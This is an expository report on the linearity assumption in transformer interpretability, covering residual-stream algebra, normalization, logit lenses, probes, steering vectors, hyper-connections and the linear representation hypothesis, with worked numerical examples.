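# The linearity assumption in transformer interpretability

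## The residual stream and four meanings of "linear"

The linearity assumption in transformer interpretability is the idea that a transformer's internal state behaves like a sum of separate parts, which researchers can read, change and trace one at a time. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, and interpretability is the attempt to work out what they compute from the numbers inside them. Many of the field's standard tools depend on some form of the assumption. But "linear" covers several distinct claims, and only one of them follows from the network's design.

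In mathematics, a function is linear when the output for the sum of two inputs equals the sum of their separate outputs, and when scaling an input scales the output by the same factor. Adding a constant makes the function affine, though people often call affine functions linear too. Calling something linear therefore means little unless the input and output are specified, and writers on transformers often don't specify them.

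### From tokens to predictions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives about 50,000 vocabulary entries and 768 numbers per vector as typical sizes for a small model. Some models also add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The model then keeps one running vector for each token, and this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name and puts the stream's width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

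A stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, then updates the stream. Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes an attention pattern, a table of weights for how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. The head multiplies the tokens' vectors by learned matrices and uses the weights to mix the results. The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times the stream's width, applies a nonlinear function such as GeLU to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the MLP would be a linear map.

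Before either sublayer reads the stream, normalization rescales it to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation; RMSNorm, which has largely replaced it, divides by the root mean square. Dividing a vector by its own size is not linear, because doubling every number in the stream leaves the normalized vector unchanged instead of doubling it.

Each sublayer then adds its output vector back into the stream. That added vector is a write. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly condensed, layer $l$ does the following:

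$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream on entry to the layer, $a_l$ is the attention write and $m_l$ the MLP write. Start from the embedding $h_0$, apply the last equation once per layer, and after $L$ layers the stream is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

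The model normalizes $h_L$ one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Four claims

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and the phrase became common. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the stream's linearity fundamental to this style of analysis. Calling the stream linear can mean at least four different things.

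The first meaning, additive writes, is that the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes. For example, in a stream of only two numbers, if the embedding is (3, 0), attention writes (1, 2) and the MLP writes (−1, 1), the stream ends at (3, 3). This claim holds exactly for any input and any weights because it restates the equation for $h_L$. It is also modest, since infinitely many combinations of writes add up to (3, 3), and some writes cancel others. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each write with the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B. Through much of the first half of the network, the writes point partly against the existing stream, which they interpret as erasing features. Around the middle this reverses, and later writes mostly strengthen what is already there.

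Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. Standard models add every layer's output with a fixed weight of 1. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these fixed weights with learned ones that depend on the input. Hyper-connections instead keep several parallel streams, and DeepSeek (2026) lists a constrained version of them among the innovations in its V4 models. Unrolling the hyper-connection update given in *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each stream is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the earlier writes. But the weights can now vary with the input, so these models have additive writes only in a looser sense.

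Shared coordinates is the claim that a direction means the same thing at different layers. If the first number in the stream tracks positive sentiment at layer 5, it should still do so at layer 20. The architecture gives some reason to expect this, since what a layer writes stays in place until a later layer changes it. But a later layer can move sentiment to a different coordinate just by adding a vector. If the stream is $(x, y)$ and a layer adds $(y - x,\; x - y)$, the result is $(y, x)$, and the second number now tracks sentiment instead of the first. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call such changes "representational drift".

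The swapping layer shows that additive writes don't imply shared coordinates, but it is easy to go from one to the other without noticing. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) calls it an exciting consequence of the residual stream view that one can decode the stream at every layer as if it were the last layer's output. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) starts from the fact that all layers share one stream and goes on to analyze a "global" direction in it, found from a single layer's activations. Both approaches may work in practice, but additive writes alone don't guarantee that they will.

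Linear propagation is the claim that a change made at one layer reaches later layers as a linear function of that change, so that doubling the change doubles its effect, and two changes together have the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an MLP writes $\max(0, x - 1)$ into $y$, and the stream starts at (0, 0). Raising $x$ by 1 leaves $y$ unchanged, but raising it by 2 raises $y$ by 1. Two increases of 1 therefore have an effect together that neither has alone, even though the final stream is in every case exactly the sum of its starting value and the write. As the computer scientist John Hewitt emphasizes in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an added vector also alters the later writes. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the GeLU curve rules out treating MLPs as linear.

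The fourth claim, linear encoding, is that the model stores features as directions whose contributions add. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as sentiment or the day of the week. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where each concept present in the input contributes one vector $c_i$. Linear encoding is the core of the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form covers all features and in its weak form only some.

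That formula looks misleadingly like the equation for $h_L$. Its terms are features, whereas the terms in the equation for $h_L$ are writes. Features and writes don't match one to one, because a write can carry many features and a feature can be built up over many writes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, moves from one sum to the other within two sentences, inferring from the additive updates that features are linear combinations of earlier outputs.

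Grammatical agreement is a small counterexample. Suppose the embedding of a verb sets $x$ to +1 for singular or −1 for plural, and an attention head sets $y$ to +1 or −1 for the number of the subject. Subject and verb agree at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and disagree at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two cases, and both have the same average, (0, 0). The stream is the sum of the two writes and contains all the information about agreement, but it has no direction for agreement until a later MLP computes one.

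A similar case arose with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that linear classifiers trained to distinguish black discs from white ones in the model's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A disc's colour depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, much as agreement depends on the combination of two numbers. Whether the encoding counted as linear therefore depended on which feature the researchers looked for.

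The last three claims are also independent of one another. The layer that swaps $x$ and $y$ preserves linear propagation and linear encoding but not shared coordinates, so evidence for either of those two properties does not establish shared coordinates.

### Which methods need which claim

| Method | What it does | Claim it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Multiplies attention patterns across layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later vector | Linear propagation between token positions |
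| Logit lens | Applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate layer | Shared coordinates |
| Linear probe | Fits a linear classifier or regression that reads a feature from activations | Linear encoding |
| Steering vector | Adds a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour | Linear encoding and some predictable propagation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary | Linear encoding |

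Rollout has the most specific requirement. For a single head, the output at token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, where $A$ is the attention pattern, $x_j$ is the normalized vector of token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. With $A$ fixed, this is linear in the $x_j$, which gives some reason to trace tokens through several layers by multiplying patterns. In a running model, however, $A$ depends on the $x_j$, and an MLP separates each attention sublayer from the next.

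Belrose and colleagues write the final logits as a function of an intermediate stream $h_l$ plus all later writes, and the logit lens sets those later writes to zero. The later writes can be subtracted because writes are additive, but reading the remainder with a matrix the model learned for its last layer also requires shared coordinates. Two successors to the lens avoid this requirement. The tuned lens trains an affine map from each layer to the last, and the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes a linear map from the model's own derivatives.

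Steering does not require strict linearity. A user who adds a "positive sentiment" vector wants more positive text, and doubling the vector need not double the effect, as long as the effect goes in the expected direction. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" invoke it mainly to justify using probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

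### Three measures of linearity

R² is the share of variance in a quantity that a fitted map explains. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), linear probes recovered a quotient that a candidate algorithm would need, and the fit had an R² of 0.96. This shows that a simple readout can recover the quotient, but leaves open whether the model uses it. R² makes linear maps between neighbouring layers look better than they are, because the old stream is part of the new one. If the writes supply a tenth of the variance and vary independently of the incoming stream, a map that only copies that stream scores 0.9.

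Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Li and colleagues report a perplexity of 14.41 for a standard model with 430 million parameters and 5.72 for one with 13 billion. Belrose and colleagues use perplexity to score the predictions they decode from each layer.

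The Jacobian is the matrix of a function's first derivatives at a point, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function near that point. It can relate the final stream to the stream at an earlier layer, as in the Jacobian lens, or to an input embedding, as in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026). The approximation can fail farther from the point. For the MLP that writes $\max(0, x - 1)$, the Jacobian at $x = 0$ predicts no change in $y$ when $x$ increases, which is correct for an increase of 1 but wrong for an increase of 3.

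This report presents the evidence on the four claims from the general to the particular. It starts with the equations, which hold whatever the weights. It then covers theories of why training might or might not produce features that are directions, followed by direct measurements of how nearly linear trained layers are. Attention rollout, the lenses and linear probes test what a linear reading of the model can recover. Steering vectors, along with experiments on small and combined changes, test how the model responds when someone alters the stream. Sparse autoencoders approximate whole activations as sums of directions, so the part they leave unexplained is also evidence. The report ends with case studies of features that form circles, helices and curves, where the strong form of linear encoding is hardest to defend.

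## What the transformer's equations guarantee

Of the four claims, only additive writes follows from the transformer's equations without further assumptions. The equations also yield stronger statements, but these describe a model in which certain quantities are frozen. How useful the statements are depends on which quantities are frozen.

### Paths through an attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues worked with small transformers that have no MLPs, and they left normalization and constant terms out of their equations. What remains is simple enough to multiply out. Let $t_j$ be the vector with a 1 at the vocabulary entry of token $j$ and 0 elsewhere, $W_E$ the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding, and $W_{OV}^h$ the product $W_O W_V$ for head $h$. With a single layer, the logits at position $i$ are

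$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j .$$

The first term is a direct path from embedding to unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can capture at most which tokens tend to follow which. Every other term passes through one head and carries information from one token.

All of this is linear in the tokens except the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$, which come from a softmax over products of the tokens' vectors. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

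A second layer adds paths that go through two heads in turn. With 12 heads per layer, there is 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through one head in each layer. A two-head path acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Virtual heads mattered little in the small two-layer models they studied. But the number of paths grows very fast as layers are added, and GPT-3's 96 attention layers, with 96 heads each, would give more than $10^{190}$.

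The expansion predicts certain mistakes. In a one-layer model, one factor determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends back to "keep", and a separate factor determines how much "keep" then promotes "mind" or "bay". A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in trained models.

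Freezing the attention patterns is harmless when describing a run that has already happened. It becomes an assumption when predicting the effect of a change, because the real patterns would respond to the change. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, show how this assumption can hide a head's importance. When a token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that token again. It can find that token because a head in the previous layer has already copied into each token's stream the identity of the token before it. With frozen patterns, deleting the earlier head doesn't change where the induction head attends, so the earlier head looks unimportant. In the running model, the deletion removes the information that the induction head uses to choose where to attend.

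### What happens to an added vector

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in. If the writes up to layer $\ell$ are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, the stream is $\mathcal{H}$ times a vector of ones, so it is linear in the writes. (Hewitt's sum omits the embedding, which doesn't affect the argument.) If someone then adds a steering vector $v$ at layer $q$, does the stream at layer $\ell$ become $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + f(v)$ for some simple $f$?

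It is neither, because $\mathcal{H}$ is no longer the same matrix. Every sublayer after $q$ receives a different input and so produces a different write. With $F_k$ for sublayer $k$, including its normalization, the change is

$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = v + \sum_{k=q}^{\ell-1} \big[F_k(h'_k) - F_k(h_k)\big].$$

If each $F_k$ were linear, the right-hand side would reduce to a fixed matrix times $v$, and linear propagation would hold. With real sublayers, each bracket depends on $v$ and on everything else in the stream, so the same $v$ can have a different effect in a different sentence. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLPs and normalization, and partly to attention, which also draws on other tokens. The additive writes property still holds, since the new stream is exactly the sum of the new writes. It therefore cannot rule out any response to $v$, however erratic.

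Hewitt extends the argument to a network with no residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. The state of this network is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. So if being such a sum makes a transformer "deeply linear", every neural network is deeply linear.

This is right as a point about the word, but residual connections still do two things that a plain network does not. First, the added vector itself, the lone $v$ in the equation above, reaches every later layer, although later writes may cancel it. A plain network passes on only what its layers compute from it. Second, residual connections give all the layers one coordinate system, because vectors from different layers must share coordinates before they can be added. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every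 matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In a plain network, one could choose a separate rotation for each layer. A feature can still move within the transformer's shared coordinate system, as in the layer that swaps $x$ and $y$.

### Linear reads and linear writes

Elhage and colleagues also describe each sublayer as reading from the stream with a linear map and writing to it with another. Hewitt rejects both claims. Hewitt's objection to the first is that starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear. An MLP ignores any direction its input matrix sends to zero, but a full-rank input matrix sends none to zero. The linear read restricts an attention head more. A head in GPT-2 Small takes its values from a 64-dimensional projection of a 768-dimensional stream, so there are 704 dimensions it can't read directly.

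On writing, Hewitt's objection depends on where the normalization sits. The note gives the MLP as the first of these formulas, while most language models use the second:

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)\big) \qquad\qquad W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

In the first formula, raising the activation of one neuron (one entry of $\sigma(\cdot)$) changes the divisor and so rescales every other neuron's contribution. The write is then not linear even in the neurons, as Hewitt says. In the second formula, known as pre-norm, each neuron adds its activation times its own column of $W_2$, so doubling the activation doubles what that neuron adds. GPT-2 uses pre-norm, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes it as the placement that modern models use. However, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 normalize the sublayers' outputs, so Hewitt's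 objection applies to them. In models that use only pre-norm, an MLP's write is linear in its neurons, though the neurons are still not linear in the stream.

### How normalization mixes coordinates

Normalization is the simplest nonlinear step and the easiest to work through by hand. For example, a stream of two numbers, (3, 4), has a root mean square of $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$.

| Added to (3, 4) | Stream | After RMSNorm |
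|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (1.18, 0.78) |
| (6, 0) | (9, 4) | (1.29, 0.57) |
| (0, 4) | (3, 8) | (0.50, 1.32) |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (0.85, 1.13) |

Adding (3, 0) doesn't change the second coordinate of the stream, but the next sublayer receives 0.78 for that coordinate instead of 1.13. Adding (6, 0) raises the first normalized coordinate by 0.44, which is less than twice the 0.33 from adding (3, 0), and no multiple of (3, 0) can raise it above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The effects of different vectors don't sum either. Adding (3, 0) or (0, 4) alone changes both normalized coordinates, but adding both vectors changes neither, because the stream doubles in length and keeps the same direction.

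The size of the effect depends on how large the push is relative to the stream. A push at right angles to the stream shrinks everything else by about 0.5% if it is a tenth as long as the stream, and by 29% if it is equally long. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a small push often gets through normalization with little distortion. In pre-norm models the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size has less effect when added at a later layer.

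Elhage and colleagues handle normalization much as they handle attention. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scales are linear or affine, so one can fold them into neighbouring matrices. The remaining step, division by the standard deviation, multiplies every path through that point by the same number. This is exact for one recorded run, but the number differs between layers and inputs, so it is hard to compare the importance of paths that pass through different normalizations.

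### Direct logit attribution and GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head contributed to a token's logit. It divides the head's write to the residual stream by the scale the final normalization used in that run, then multiplies the result by the token's unembedding vector. Because all the writes add up to the final residual stream, the contributions calculated this way for every write add up to the actual logit, apart from a constant.

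Suppose the final stream is (6, 4), the head wrote (3, 0), and the logits of tokens A and B are the two normalized coordinates. Direct logit attribution credits the head with contributing 3/5.10 = 0.59 to A's logit and nothing to B's. If we instead remove the head's write from the final stream and normalize again, A's logit falls by only 0.33 and B's rises by 0.35. Attribution divides up the logits the model produced, while removal measures how they would change without the write. The two methods would give the same result if the stream were not normalized.

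Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared every attention head's share of the logit with the effect of removing that head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the removal effect. The shares add up exactly to the logit, but they poorly predict the effect of removing a head, even when no later layers can change in response.

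They then removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes it affine. Replacing all of them at once breaks the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained briefly after each replacement, with an added loss term that kept the residual stream's standard deviation similar across tokens. The runs used about half a million tokens per training step and, in total, between 0.3% and 1% as much data as the original training. The penalties below are relative to the better of the original model and a copy that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms.

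| Model | Training steps | Extra loss on OpenWebText | Extra loss on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a penalty of 0.025 means a perplexity about 2.6% higher, and 0.096 means about 10%. OpenWebText is the web text used for the extra training. The Pile is a more varied collection, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The filter matters a great deal for the largest model. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, but the medians are close (1.09 and 1.01), and a handful of sequences cause nearly all of the increase. Normalization keeps the unembedding's input at a fixed size however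 large the residual stream becomes. Without it, nothing limits how extreme the logits can get on an unusual input.

In the modified GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution matches the removal effect exactly, as follows from the algebra. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation in the middle of the network with its value from another input. These estimates depend on every later layer, and those layers still contain the softmax and the MLPs, which are probably a larger obstacle than LayerNorm.

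GPT-2 also makes use of LayerNorm's division. Some of its neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so direct logit attribution assigns them almost no effect. But these neurons change the length of the residual stream, which, through the final LayerNorm, scales all the logits up or down together and makes the prediction more or less confident. Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive in the models without LayerNorm.

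GPT-2 can therefore do nearly as well with affine steps in place of LayerNorm, at least on ordinary text. But this result applies to retrained models, and Baroni and colleagues warn against treating them as exact substitutes for the originals.

### A different matrix for every input

Freezing can go much further than attention patterns and normalization. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied it to complete models, MLPs included, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other families. The trick is that each nonlinear step in these models amounts to a vector times a multiplier that itself depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies the stream by one over its root mean square. The Swish function, common in recent MLPs, multiplies $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Attention multiplies the value vectors by the attention pattern. Golden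 runs a model on one sequence, holds every multiplier at its value for that sequence, and is left with nothing but matrix products:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, $y^*$ is the model's final vector, and each $J_i^{+}$ is a matrix. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because software can find them by differentiating the model while treating the multipliers as constants. The equation reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the same work, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. The match is exact apart from rounding, since the error shrinks as numerical precision increases.

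The match is also weak evidence of linearity, because a nonlinear function can equal a linear one at a single input. For example, $x^2$ equals $3x$ at $x = 3$ and $5x$ at $x = 5$. A function is linear across inputs only if the same matrix works for all of them, but Golden has to compute new matrices for every sequence. Even for a given sequence, the matrices aren't unique. Many recent MLPs multiply two terms, $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and $Zx$, and Golden freezes the first and leaves the second free. Freezing $Zx$ and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give a different matrix with exactly the same output.

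The matrices also don't describe how the model responds to a change. In the RMSNorm example, freezing the divisor at its value for (3, 4) predicts that adding (3, 0) will give (1.70, 1.13), but the true result is (1.18, 0.78). The prediction is wrong even for very small changes. At (3, 4), increasing the first coordinate raises its normalized value at a rate of 0.18 per unit and lowers the second normalized value at a rate of 0.14, while freezing the divisor gives rates of 0.28 and 0. The ordinary Jacobian, which the Jacobian lens uses, gives the correct rates but does not reproduce the model's output when multiplied by the input. In deep networks built only from ReLU functions and matrices, with no added constants, the ordinary Jacobian does reproduce the output, and it stays the same within a region of inputs.

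Golden acknowledges that the match does not extend to nearby inputs, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always token embeddings, never the points between them. That seems fair for explaining a single prediction, but a steering vector moves the residual stream to those in-between points.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest output directions in later layers of Llama 3.1 8B decode to words such as "bridge" and "Golden", though those in early layers are unintelligible. In another experiment, Golden blended matrices computed from "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, and the model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Matrices that captured the layers' general computation would have processed the new prompt as the layers do, but these pulled the output towards the old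 prompt. Whether one fixed matrix can approximate a trained layer over many inputs has to be measured.

### Models that replace the plain sum

All of this assumes that layers add their writes to a single stream with a weight of 1. Models with hyper-connections typically have four. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, the update in Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, is, in simpler notation,

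$$X_{l+1} = R_l X_l + c_l\, F_l(b_l X_l).$$

The weights $b_l$ combine the streams into one input for the sublayer, $c_l$ distributes the sublayer's write among the streams, and $R_l$ mixes the streams. All three depend on the input. A write from an early layer passes through every later $R$. Since $R$ mixes whole streams and never the coordinates within a stream, the write keeps its direction, and only its amount in each stream changes.

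In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing could amplify a signal by up to about 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their manifold-constrained version, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts, requires the entries of $R$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. For example, if $R$ keeps 90% of each of two streams and swaps the other 10% at each layer, a write $w$ that starts in the first stream becomes $(0.9w, 0.1w)$ after one layer and $(0.82w, 0.18w)$ after two.

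The constraint restores much of the ordinary arithmetic. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the total over all streams unchanged. That total is therefore a running sum in which each layer sets the weight of its own write and no later layer changes it. Because the rows sum to 1, a vector $v$ added equally to all the streams passes through every later mixing step intact, as in an ordinary transformer. However, adding $v$ can change $R$, and therefore how everything else is mixed, which doesn't happen in an ordinary transformer. The guarantees also hold only approximately in practice, because the training code approximates the constraint. Xie and colleagues measured a combined gain of up to 1.6, where exact sums would give 1.

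Mixing may be a minor complication. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the mixing matrices in several constrained models ended training close to the identity, so each stream kept nearly everything written to it. But sublayers still read weighted combinations of the streams rather than their sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. For instance, someone using the logit lens has to choose which stream or combination of streams to decode.

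Attention Residuals depart further from the plain sum. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier writes, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax and sum to 1. The softmax compares the normalized writes with a vector that layer $l$ has learned. Changing one write therefore changes its own weight and, because the weights must sum to 1, the weights of all the others.

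*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that groups consecutive sublayers into blocks so that the model stores fewer vectors. Writes within a block add up in the ordinary way, and the softmax weights apply to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version, with four transformer layers per block. The model keeps no single running state between blocks. A write from layer 5 could make up a tenth of the input to layer 40 and almost none of the input to layer 41, so anyone who says the stream contains a feature at some depth has to specify which layer's mixture they mean.

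## Theory of features as directions and of superposition

If a transformer represents features as directions, it does so because of training, since its equations don't require it. Theorists have tried to explain why training would favour this linear encoding. They have also studied the related question of how many directions a residual stream of fixed width can hold.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

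The idea that features are directions is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers noticed a pattern in word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. The step from "man" to "woman" nearly matches the step from "king" to "queen". If one gender vector takes every masculine word to its feminine partner, then "man is to woman as king is to what?" can be answered by computing woman − man + king and finding the nearest word. With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, this method reportedly gave the correct answer to 75% of such questions. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's accuracy fell below 30% on a larger set of analogies called BATS.

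The modern wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also co-written by Elhage: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

The claim that features are directions can mean that all features are directions (the strong version) or that only some are (the weak version). Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating the two readings in 2024. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is almost certainly true, but no experiment can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature that failed.

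Even the strong version does not cover what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. For example, a chess program might move its knights legally because of the way many small computations combine, without storing the rule in any variable. A complete list of a model's features would omit this kind of knowledge, whether or not every feature was a direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a causal version of the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They consider concepts with two values, each represented by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". "Linear" could mean that the differences between such pairs share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Much of the paper is about when these meanings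 coincide.

### Which model, layer, feature and data

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. They propose that any claim should name a model, a layer $l$, a feature $f$ and a dataset $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell_f\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

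where $y_f(x)$ is the feature's true value for input $x$, $\ell_f$ measures the error of the linear readout, and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept.

In the Othello model, for example, with a tolerance of 1% error at the fourth of seven layers, the claim is true for "my disc or your disc" but false for "black or white". At a tolerance of 40% it would be true for both, so a claim with no stated tolerance can be true or false depending on which tolerance the reader assumes.

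This condition concerns only whether someone can decode the feature. Lee and colleagues treat the model's use of the feature as a separate claim, which must be tested by changing the representation to encode a different value and checking that the output changes to match. If a layer writes sentiment along a direction that no later head, MLP or unembedding vector uses, a probe could decode the sentiment perfectly even though changing it would have no effect on the output. Probing studies usually support claims about decoding, while steering studies usually support claims about use. Researchers who cite probing studies to justify steering, or steering studies to justify probing, assume a link between decoding and use that they could have tested.

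### From parallel differences to probes and steering

Park and colleagues start from the output. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the vector that the unembedding receives for context $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of word $y$. The softmax then gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

Suppose that this difference, the one between "woman" and "man", and all similar differences point in a single direction $\bar\gamma$. Then $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$ gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The direction is therefore a linear probe that needs no training.

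Steering requires a different vector, $\bar\lambda$. Its dot product with the gender direction must be positive, and its dot product with the direction of any concept that varies independently of gender, such as language (English or French), must be zero. Adding $c\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ then raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$ and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

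The relation between the two vectors depends on how angles are measured, which training doesn't determine. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves all the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ unchanged, so the model makes identical predictions. For example, suppose gender is the direction (1, 0) and language is (0, 1). If $A$ keeps (1, 0) and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), the angle between them falls from 90° to 45°, but the model's outputs stay the same.

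Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles, so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate this causal inner product as $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying the probe direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ then gives the steering direction.

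The derivation requires concepts with two values, words from which those values can be read, and enough independent concepts to span the whole space. It also assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. A family of inner products satisfies these assumptions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction more than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In a steering example, adding more of the gender vector changed the model's top continuation of "Long live the" from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the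 top five.

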